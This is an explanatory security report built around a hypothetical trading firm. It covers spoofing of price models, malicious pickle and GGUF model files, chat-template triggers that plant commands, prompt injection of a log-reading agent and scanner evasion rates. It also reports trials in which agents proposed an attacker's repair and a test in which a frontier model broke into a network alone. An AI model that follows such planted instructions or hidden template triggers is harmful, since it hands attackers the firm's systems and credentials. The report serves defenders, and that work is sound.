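The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010, and Knight was the first firm penalised for breaking it, paying $12 million. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give their clients access to one. They must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. They must also restrict who can use their trading systems, and send immediate reports of trades to the staff who monitor them. With narrow exceptions, the firm must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. If Larkfield trades through a US broker, the broker's limits apply to its orders, but they protect the broker's capital and may be far too high to protect Larkfield's.

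The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, go into more detail and apply to the trading firm itself. The firm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. An algorithm that repeats the same action too often must switch off until a person restarts it. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders, and its real-time monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event.

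The EU rules also require someone chosen by senior management to review any material change before it goes live, and the firm must record who made the change, who approved it and when. A new weight that reverses a model's trades ought to count as material. A firm that applied these rules to its parameters as well as its code would have had some of the protection that Two Sigma lacked.

Supervisors still find gaps in the basic controls. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reported in 2025 that some firms had set their order limits at unreasonable levels or could not explain how they had chosen them. Some relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them. In August 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of firms that trade with their own money. It found better controls than in earlier years, but also incomplete testing records, and compliance staff who lacked the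 technical knowledge to question the traders. The AFM's April 2026 warning about self-learning models suggests that compliance staff will find this questioning harder, since they can read a fixed trading rule but not the reasons for a neural network's forecast.

### Losses too small for any limit

An attacker who knows or guesses Larkfield's limits can stay below them. If spoofing costs the firm $2,000 a day, the losses will never reach the daily limit of $20,000, but they will total $500,000 over 250 trading days. Lowering the limit to $2,000 would stop trading on many ordinary days.

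Two Sigma's losses were of this kind, relative to the firm's size. The $165 million built up over about 21 months, or roughly $8 million a month, at a firm managing more than $60 billion. Other clients gained more than $400 million from the same changes, so the net effect was a gain, and a limit on the firm's total losses would not have caught the problem. Larkfield should track results separately for each model and each group of clients, and investigate unexplained gains as well as losses.

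Small losses are hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose Larkfield's daily profit typically varies by $10,000 either way (its standard deviation). The average over n days then varies by about 10,000 / √n. For a drop of $2,000 a day to be twice that figure, Larkfield needs

n = (2 × 10,000 / 2,000)² = 100 days

By then the attacker has cost Larkfield $200,000. Larkfield can shorten this time by measuring only how the price moves in the few seconds after each trade, which is what the model tries to predict. This excludes much of the market's later movement. If that reduced the daily variation to $2,500, the same calculation would give about six days.

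The firm could also compare the results of trades that followed a large order with those of its other trades. If it keeps losing money when a large order appears just before its trade and disappears just after, somebody may be spoofing it. This analysis can produce false suspicions, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders.

### Training the model to resist manipulation

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to mislead, which none of the protections so far does. Ordinary training chooses the parameters that give the smallest error on past data. Adversarial training first alters each example, within set limits, to make the error as large as possible, then chooses the parameters that give the smallest error on the altered examples.

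For Larkfield's linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. If an attacker can move the imbalance by up to d, the forecast can move by up to d times the imbalance weight, w. The worst error on each example is therefore

worst error = ordinary error + d × |w|

where both errors are sizes without a sign. Training on the worst errors pushes w towards zero, because a smaller weight gives the attacker less influence.

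Suppose this reduces the weight from 2 to 1. In the attack from the start of the Larkfield example, a rival offers 1,000 extra shares and lowers the imbalance from 0.2 to −0.4. The forecast is now 1 × (−0.4) + 0.2 = −0.2 cents instead of −0.6, so Larkfield avoids a bad sale. But without the rival's offer, the forecast is 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 cents, below the 0.5 at which Larkfield buys, so the firm also misses a good purchase.

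The neural network that Nehemya and colleagues retrained on tampered data also became less accurate on genuine data. Even a small loss of accuracy can make a price model useless, whereas an image classifier can often lose some and still be useful.

Training examples are also a problem, because adding an order to past market data can change the right answer. Altering a few pixels in a photograph of a cat doesn't change the right answer, but a large sell order may push the price down, even if the person who placed it plans to cancel it. Past data contain only what happened without the extra order, so nobody knows the right answer for the altered example. A model trained to ignore such orders will also ignore some that contain real information.

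The designer must also decide which changes to the inputs the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Allowing any small change would include order books that could not exist. A realistic set has to limit orders to whole shares and account for the cost of each order and the chance that it trades. A model that resists false orders may not resist a tampered feed, where changes cost the attacker nothing. Larkfield would also have to repeat the whole process every night, because an ordinary refit would restore the old weight.

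For these reasons, adversarial training is a poor first defence for a firm like Larkfield. Choosing features that cost more to fake may work better. The model could count completed trades, or only orders that have stayed in the book for at least a second, which would force a spoofer to risk having the false order filled. Either change would also make the forecast slower to react to honest orders, so Larkfield would have to measure on its own data whether the remaining advantage was worth trading on.

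## Software, model files and outside providers that both systems rely on

Larkfield wrote little of the software that its two models depend on. The nightly refit uses free Python libraries, and another library sends the agent's requests to the LLM. The LLM comes from an outside company, either as a file or as an online service. An attacker who gets into any of these can steal passwords or run commands without misleading a model.

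### Model files that can run code

Two weights fit in a database table, but larger models need files. Suppose Larkfield replaces its linear price model with several hundred decision trees built with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Developers often save such models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, or with joblib, which uses pickle underneath.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild a saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that one instruction can import almost any Python function by name and another can call it. A harmless file might use these instructions to rebuild a table of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs while the model is loading, and the model may work normally afterwards.

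Write access to a pickle file is more dangerous than write access to the table of weights. Someone who replaces the file can run commands with the trading program's permissions and use its exchange login, whereas changing a weight can only alter forecasts.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since at least 2011, but pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In March 2025, about 45 per cent of them contained a pickle file.

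Other formats allow less:

| Format | Typical use | What loading a file should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | scikit-learn and many PyTorch models | Anything that Python can do |
| skops | scikit-learn models | Rebuild only the types of object that the user trusts |
| ONNX | Models that only need to make predictions | Set up calculations from a limited list of operations |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Decision trees built with XGBoost | Rebuild the trees |
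| Safetensors | Neural networks, including LLMs | Read numbers |
| GGUF | LLMs that a firm runs itself | Read numbers, settings and a chat template |

scikit-learn's *Model persistence*, the library's official guide, calls ONNX the most secure option for its models. It suits Larkfield's trading program, which needs forecasts but not the original Python object. Some models can't be converted, and the guide still recommends running ONNX files in a restricted environment, because a file can demand excessive computation.

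The safety of a file format also depends on the software that reads it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in skops and in Keras, a neural network library with a "safe mode", each of which let a malicious model run code. Both libraries describe models in JSON, which is only text, but they turn the text into Python objects, and their checks on that step were incomplete. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code". The developers have fixed the flaws.

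Reassuring names such as "safe mode" may make users less careful. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people with experience of sharing models a line of code that loaded a Keras model. With safe mode off, 83 per cent worried that the model might run code, compared with 15 per cent when it was on.

### How well file scanners work

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so attackers can evade them by using a function that isn't listed. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that an attacker could use, and the best of four scanners missed 89 per cent of them. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a neural network library, instead allows only functions on a list of safe ones, and is now the default.

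Kellas and colleagues compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) used 3,000 of each and designed their malicious files to evade scanners. The table gives the percentage of malicious files each tool missed and the percentage of harmless files it rejected.

| Tool | Missed, Kellas and colleagues | Rejected, Kellas and colleagues | Missed, Pradhan and colleagues | Rejected, Pradhan and colleagues |
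|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 100 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 11 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 48 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0 | 94 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 38 | 32 | 2 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 20 | not tested | not tested |

ModelTracer loads the file and watches for actions such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It does not watch for reading or writing files, which explains many of its misses in the first study. Pradhan and colleagues mostly used commands and remote-control connections, which ModelTracer does watch for. Fickling caught every malicious file in their test but also rejected nearly every harmless one, so it would be little help to a busy team.

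All the misses behind the restricted loader's 32 per cent came from one attack, in which the victim first installs a Python package that replaces a component the loader trusts. Someone who can get Larkfield to install a malicious package can usually run code already. The loader's rejection rate in the first study was high, but all 95 rejected models came from just four libraries. The loader is better protection than a scanner for firms whose models it can load.

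A clean scan may also mean that the scanner couldn't read the file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious skops files to Hugging Face, with the site's permission. None of its scanners supported the format, but it labelled both files "Safe".

### Instructions hidden in an LLM's files

LLM files can carry instructions as well as code. A chat template in the file turns each conversation into the text that the model reads, and it can add words that the user never sees. A November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to Düzgün (2026), *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

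In two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the model's data, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. The attacker later changed the template so that the model would begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if a user ran it.

Another attacker's template was activated by a trigger phrase in the user's message. It then added a false order for an agent to download and run a script. If Larkfield's software places log records in the user's message, an outsider could supply the phrase in a browser description. No one has reported such an attack on a log reader, but it would be much easier than getting an unaltered model to follow the same order.

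Safetensors files leave no room for a hidden program, because the loader rejects any file with unexplained data. They can still come with a malicious template in a separate file, or with Python code that a library runs if the user allows it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose code stole credentials. Hugging Face disabled the attacker's 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and the security company JFrog found no real victims. Refusing permission to run such code usually prevents this, but Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports three flaws in the Diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code without permission.

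### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free Python library and gateway that lets programs send requests to many LLM providers in the same way. The machine that runs it often holds the access keys for all those providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software, and it exposed the token they used to publish new versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for remote logins and tokens for managing servers. The code sent what it found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. *litellm pypi packages compromised,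 infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) notes that in one version the code ran every time Python started, so it ran even when a program did not use LiteLLM.

The discovery was partly luck. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* credits it to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, whose computer the malware disrupted. Trend Micro explains that a bug made the malware start new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

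PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM packages 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says it took about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index. Developers and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official packaged server was not affected because its developers had specified an exact version of every component.

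In August 2026, researchers analysed an archive of the stolen data. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the archive included material linked to 2,488 business domains from build servers, which automatically test and package software. Corgea (2026) cites a separate count of 78,330 secrets at 2,186 organisations, and warns against blaming LiteLLM for all of them. SOCRadar found that 95 per cent of the affected organisations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. Most of the theft therefore seems to have started with Trivy, a security tool, so a firm that had fixed its LiteLLM version could still have lost its credentials.

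A similar attack followed in May. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that attackers published a malicious version of the Python package for Mistral, a French LLM provider, along with malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages. Researchers at Aikido Security found the malicious Mistral version, which ran its code whenever a program imported the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without that package. Larkfield could also reduce its exposure by depending on fewer packages, since an agent that uses only one provider may not need a gateway.

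### What an outside provider receives

If Larkfield uses a hosted LLM, it sends the provider whatever its logs contain. If a client types a password into the user name box, the log will show a failed login for an unknown user, with the password in plain text. Web addresses in the logs may contain tokens that let anyone who copies them act as the client. A few weeks of the order program's logs would reveal the firm's positions and probably its pre-trade limits, and a rival who knew those limits could keep a manipulation below them.

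The prompts and answers then form a second archive. The provider may keep them to investigate abuse, the gateway for billing, and Larkfield's developers to find faults. The firm might delete its logs after a year and let only four people search them, but neither rule applies to these copies unless somebody extends it. The answers can be more useful to an attacker than the raw logs because they summarise the firm's weaknesses in plain English.

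Outside providers have leaked data. Moia and colleagues cite a fault in an open-source library that exposed ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and payment details. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to the Chinese provider DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats and secret keys.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep output it would normally have deleted. The order covered many business customers who sent requests through OpenAI's programming interface, but not those with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. The obligation ended that September.

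### When the provider changes or stops the model

A hosted model can change while Larkfield's own software stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT within days because the update had made the model too agreeable. A log reader with the same change might accept more cover stories, although nobody seems to have measured this. The only sign Larkfield would see is a rise in alerts closed by the model, with no error message.

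Most large providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which protects them from planned changes until the provider retires that version. Faults in the provider's systems can still affect the model's answers. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that three such faults had intermittently worsened Claude's answers over the previous weeks, even though customers were still requesting the same models.

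Outages are easier to notice. OpenAI's services had high error rates for much of 10 June 2025. The SIEM's rules would keep working in an outage, but the on-call engineer would have to read every alert without a summary. An attacker might also cause an outage for Larkfield alone, by triggering so many alerts that the firm used up its allowance of requests. Larkfield's software should therefore send an alert straight to a person whenever the model fails to answer within, say, two minutes, and must never treat an alert as harmless because no answer came.

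### Hosted and self-run models

Running an LLM on its own servers would keep Larkfield's logs inside the firm and let it decide when the model changes, but the firm would also become responsible for the model files and the server software. Such software has had serious flaws. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several popular programs for running LLMs, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, had accepted pickle data over internal network connections, which meant that an attacker who could reach one of them could run code on the server.

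Models that a firm can download may also be easier to mislead than hosted ones, as the three open-weight models tested by Kurakin and colleagues were. There are exceptions, such as Kimi K2.5, which resisted planted commands better than the hosted GPT-4o in Shah's LogJack test.

| Question | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs? | The provider, and anyone who breaks into it | Larkfield, and anyone who breaks into it |
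| Who decides when the model changes? | The provider, within the contract | Larkfield |
| What can stop it? | Provider faults, network faults, request limits | Larkfield's own hardware and software faults |
| Who repairs the server software? | The provider | Larkfield |
| Can an attacker practise on an exact copy? | Only through the provider's service | Yes, if the attacker knows which model it is |

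For a small firm, the best choice of model probably depends on the task. An agent that can change firewall rules needs strong resistance to prompt injection, which favours a leading hosted model, with secrets removed from the logs before it receives them. A self-run model with no tools could summarise the order program's logs, where confidentiality matters more and outsiders can write little of the text. A firm that already keeps its logs with a large cloud company can often rent a commercial model from the same company, so fewer new organisations handle the data.

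### Protections, in order

The first step is to remove secrets before they reach the logs, which keeps them out of every later copy too. Larkfield's portal probably hides the password field already. The team can extend this to unknown user names, tokens in web addresses, and order sizes that the agent doesn't need. Searching for text that looks like a password won't catch everything, since a password typed in the user name box may look like an ordinary name. Replacing the whole field with a fingerprint calculated with a secret key is safer, and it keeps repeated attempts visible, as AIOpsShield's labels do.

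The next step is to set every package to an exact version and check that each download is the expected file. A lock file makes both possible by listing the exact versions with a fingerprint of each one. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing packages, records the versions without the fingerprints. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. The malicious packages of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, a communications company attacked in the same campaign, were each available for less than four hours, well within that waiting period. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the wait.

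Larkfield probably has lock files for its portal but may not have them for researchers' experiments, the nightly refit or the security scanners on its build servers. Fixing library versions also helps keep forecasts correct, because scikit-learn does not support loading a model saved with a different version and warns that the results may differ. Larkfield should also record fingerprints of its model files, chat templates and settings. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the team approved, so somebody still has to check the file before its first use. If Larkfield manages its models with MLflow, a widely used tool, it can turn on a setting that blocks models able to run code when they load. The setting also blocks some files that explain a model's predictions, because they still use pickle.

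Isolation limits what malicious code can reach. The refitting machine needs the price history but not the exchange login, and the trading machine needs approved weights but not the public internet. Larkfield already has a firewall, which probably controls incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones. Allowing outgoing connections only to listed addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending credentials to its false address. If Hugging Face were on the list, however, this would not have stopped the malware that JFrog found, which sent stolen data through Hugging Face. A separate machine with no valuable credentials should therefore download new models, convert them to a safer format and pass on only the approved files.

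Each credential should expire quickly and allow only one job. Okta, which sells login systems, points out that organisations often connect AI agents to their data with long-lasting tokens that work from any computer. Larkfield's employees probably use two-step logins, but its programs may still use passwords that nobody has changed for years. The agent could instead receive a token each hour that works only from its own server and can only search the SIEM. Malware on that server could still use the token for up to an hour, so limiting the token's permissions matters as much as making it expire quickly.

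Contract terms come last because they can't prevent a theft. Larkfield should ask how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, who can read them, whether it trains models on them, and how soon it reports a breach. It also needs enough notice to test a replacement before the provider changes or retires a model version. Larkfield's standard supplier contract probably covers breaches and confidentiality but not model changes. If Larkfield is in the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such contracts to cover data protection, service levels and help during incidents since January 2025. A small firm can seldom negotiate with a large LLM provider, so it may have to compare the standard plans and pay for one that stores nothing.

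## Deciding which protection to fund first

Larkfield can't afford every protection at once. To choose among them, its security team has to estimate how likely each kind of loss is, how much it would cost and how much each protection would reduce it. Published surveys give some idea of the cost, but they are a poor guide to how likely a loss is at any one firm.

### What the breach surveys count

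IBM's latest annual report on data breaches (2026), based on a survey by the research firm Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches cost an average of $4.99 million. Attackers compromised AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure in 21 per cent of these breaches, up from 13 per cent a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

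Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so 21 per cent is not the chance that a firm will have an AI breach this year. If one firm in ten had a breach each year (an invented figure) and 21 per cent of those breaches involved AI, a firm's yearly chance of an AI breach would be about 2 per cent. The figure may have risen from 13 per cent only because more organisations now run AI.

The cost figures need similar care. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from prompt injection at $5.89 million. But only about 126 organisations in the survey had an AI-related breach, and prompt injection was one of several types, so the average may depend on very few cases. The survey also leaves out the largest breaches. It covers breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).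 That article wrongly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, when it is IBM's figure for breaches in which the attackers used AI. Larkfield's team should therefore check IBM's own pages before putting a number in a budget request.

IBM's findings on causes are more useful for setting priorities. The most common causes of AI breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces and misconfigured cloud services (27 per cent each). Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for their AI, against 60 per cent of the whole sample. These figures imply that about 32 per cent of the organisations without access controls had an AI breach, compared with about 4 per cent of those with them.

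The real difference may be smaller, because an organisation that has just had an AI breach is likely to judge its controls harshly. IBM's researchers blame "basic enforcement gaps" that even unsophisticated attackers can exploit (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger sample of more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. It counts an incident as a breach only if somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised party.

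Many of the losses Larkfield must consider are not breaches by this definition. If planted text leads the agent to install a vulnerable version of a program, that is an incident, but it becomes a breach only if somebody then takes data. A rival who places false orders has not compromised any of Larkfield's systems, so the loss probably would not count even as an incident. The absence of such cases from breach surveys is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

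In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake its percentages for probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of the breaches, but this does not mean that a firm has a 48 per cent chance of being hit. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it and a contributor finds out. Verizon puts the random error in its breach figures at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but acknowledges that its sample is also biased, for example because publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones.

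MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which is specific to AI, listed 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 42 that November. MITRE (2026) credits a single project with more than 20 new ones. The growth is partly due to the effort people put into the catalogue, and some of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. ATLAS can show Larkfield's team whether an attack has ever happened, but not how often, because nobody counts the firms that ran similar systems without trouble.

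### Whether attackers compute adversarial examples

Most of the research on how to mislead price models uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output, or its error, changes when each input changes slightly. The gradient of the Larkfield linear model's forecast is its two weights, 2 and 0.5. For a neural network, a program has to calculate the gradient from the model's parameters.

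In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers seldom go to this trouble. The paper's evidence includes the entries to a 2021 contest to fool anti-phishing models and 100 phishing pages that evaded a detector. The makers of those pages used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

A model is usually one part of a larger system, so an attacker can often go around it, and may still face other checks after fooling it. Attackers have limited time and money, so they settle for the least demanding method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider how much time and money an attack takes when deciding which threats matter.

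Later work on systems that detect network intrusions reaches the same conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that research on these attacks has neglected how modern models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and usually can't query it. It judges that blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, are more practical for an attacker, and that most defences against gradient attacks require a lot of resources for what they achieve.

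One objection is that attackers can craft misleading inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This could well work for malware, which an attacker can test in private. On an exchange, however, each trial is an order that somebody might accept, so the attacker risks making an unwanted trade.

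The evidence also comes from attacks that people could see. Researchers can collect phishing pages, but a data feed altered by 0.02 per cent looks normal, and a trading firm that discovered one might tell nobody. So a lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare when the target is a price model than when the attack is phishing.

For Larkfield, the argument still counts against adversarial training, which defends against carefully calculated inputs. Michael Coscia, the futures trader convicted of spoofing, profited from false orders without calculating gradients. Prompt injection, however, takes one web request and a few sentences of plain English, and is the kind of simple tactic that Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to prefer.

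### How attackers' own AI changes the odds

AI is also making more difficult attacks cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a test on a simulated company network. The network's design had been through a security review, and the institute had not planted any way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience.

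The test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But attackers may soon have a similar model without safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, though it cautioned that this gap might not hold for more recent advances.

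Cheaper intrusion should lead Larkfield's team to raise its risk estimate for the table of weights more than its estimate for the log fields. Tampering with the table requires a foothold inside the firm, and a $50 intrusion would remove much of that obstacle. Planting text in a log was already almost free, although AI can help an attacker refine a cover story.

Records of actual misuse suggest a more gradual change. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. However, they selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts had used Claude to help move between machines inside a victim's network.

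Verizon analysed 793 of Anthropic's cases and found that less than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved rare techniques. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques for getting into an organisation, yet its share of actual breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that the data predate the latest frontier models.

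Estimates of likelihood now go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, the institute's estimate of the doubling time was eight months. The team should revise its probabilities at least twice a year, although AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into more attacks on Larkfield.

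### Three questions for a first sort

Before estimating anything, the team can sort its systems by whether an outsider can write the input, whether the output takes effect without review, and whether the firm can reverse the harm.

| Component | Can an outsider write the input? | Does the output act without review? | Can Larkfield reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summaries | Yes | No, an engineer reads them | Often, unless they hide a theft |
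| Agent's repair commands | Yes | Yes | A restart, yes; a theft through a reopened flaw, no |
| Price model's reading of the order book | Yes, by placing orders | Yes, within the pre-trade limits | No, completed trades usually stand |
| Stored weights | Not without a foothold | Yes | The weights, yes; the trades, no |
| Price history for the nightly refit | Only by trading | Yes | The history, yes; the trades, no |

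The repair commands and the order book get the worst answers to all three questions. Pre-trade limits already restrict what a misled price model can do, so the repair commands should come first. Answering the three questions takes an afternoon and needs no figures, so it is a good way to decide what to do this month.

The three questions can also mislead because they ignore the size of a loss and the price of preventing it. For example, the stored weights look fairly safe because an outsider can't normally write to them, but an employee can, and the losses could be very large.

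### Dividing the savings by the cost

Expected annual loss is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by what it would cost. A protection's value is the amount by which it reduces that figure, and dividing by the yearly cost makes different protections comparable:

ratio = (probability before − probability after) × loss / yearly cost

A ratio above 1 means the protection saves, on average, more than it costs. The figures in this table are invented for Larkfield.

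| Protection | Yearly probability, before and after | Loss | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's command rights | 10% → 1% | $5 million | $450,000 | $50,000 | 9 |
| Second approver for parameters | 5% → 1% | $20 million | $800,000 | $150,000 | 5.3 |
| Mask log fields | 20% → 5% | $1 million | $150,000 | $60,000 | 2.5 |
| Second data feed | 2% → 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 |
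| Adversarial training | 0.5% → 0.4% | $5 million | $5,000 | $150,000 | 0.03 |

For the first row, the calculation is (0.10 − 0.01) × $5 million / $50,000 = 9. The loss in the masking row is what a false summary might cost by delaying the response to an attack. It does not include damage from harmful commands.

The yearly cost should include staff time and lost benefits as well as invoices. Masking might cost $120,000 to build and $20,000 a year to maintain, which comes to $60,000 a year if the build cost is spread over three years. Removing command rights needs almost no new software, so most of its $50,000 yearly cost would pay for engineers to carry out repairs at night.

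The firm would also give up some of the speed it wanted from the agent. IBM found that breaches cost an average of $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation in their security work, although those organisations may also be better run. Larkfield would keep part of that benefit, because the agent could still read logs and suggest repairs. The yearly cost of adversarial training leaves out the profit Larkfield would lose from a less accurate price model, so 0.03 is an overestimate.

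Larkfield's team should compare the combinations of protections it can afford as well as the individual ratios, because the protection with the highest ratio is not always the best one to buy first. Suppose the firm has $150,000 to spend. If it worked down the list from the highest ratio, it would remove command rights and then mask the log fields, because it could no longer afford the second approver. This would cost $110,000 and save $600,000 a year, assuming the savings can be added together. The second approver alone would use the whole budget and save $800,000 a year. With $200,000, the firm could afford the approver and the removal of command rights, and save $1.25 million a year.

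Ordinary security measures belong in the same table. Software vulnerabilities were the most common way in for attackers in Verizon's data, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches with a known point of entry. Half of the organisations took more than 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If Larkfield is equally slow, faster patching may have a higher ratio than any of the AI protections on its list.

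### When two protections stop the same attack

The ratios assume that each protection works alone. Masking hides outsiders' text from the model, so it should also prevent some of the attacks that lead the agent to run a harmful command. Suppose it stops three quarters of them. The yearly probability of a harmful command falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent, which saves another 0.075 × $5 million = $375,000. Masking now has a ratio of

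($150,000 + $375,000) / $60,000 = 8.75

Removing command rights is worth less once masking is in place. It still stops nine tenths of the remaining command attacks, but this lowers the probability only from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. The saving is 0.0225 × $5 million = $112,500, and the ratio falls from 9 to 2.25.

The order hardly matters if Larkfield intends to buy both protections. The total saving is $637,500 either way, and masking has a ratio of about 3.1 if it comes after removing the command rights. If the firm can afford only one this year, the two are almost equal, but removing the rights is safer because it does not depend on the team having found every field that an outsider can write to.

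Overlap also reduces the value of protections against large trading losses. Suppose tighter pre-trade limits would cut the loss caused by altered weights from $20 million to $4 million. The second approver would then save 0.04 × $4 million = $160,000 a year, barely more than it costs. Larkfield should recalculate the whole table after each purchase.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Larkfield has to estimate the chance that an outsider will misuse its agent next year, because there is no figure to look up. Martin-Vegue recommends starting with the pattern of breaches in a firm's own industry and adjusting for evidence about the firm. The strongest evidence includes the firm's past incidents, what hired testers find, whether it has the gaps that attackers exploited elsewhere, and how well it detects problems. Insurers' questionnaires and conversations with similar firms are weaker evidence.

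The team can also estimate the chance that somebody tries an attack separately from the chance that it works. The agents in the AIOpsDoom trials proposed the attacker's repair 90 per cent of the time. If a real attempt on Larkfield's agent worked as often, an estimated 10 per cent yearly probability of a successful attack would imply about one attempt every nine years. The team can discuss whether that is realistic more easily than a bare 10 per cent. If cheaper AI tools tripled the number of attempts, the yearly probability would rise to around 30 per cent even if nothing changed at Larkfield.

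The team can also calculate the smallest reduction in probability that would justify a protection's cost, which is the yearly cost divided by the loss. For command rights, this is $50,000 / $5 million, or 1 percentage point. The team estimated a reduction of 9 points, so command rights would still be worth funding even if that estimate were much too high.

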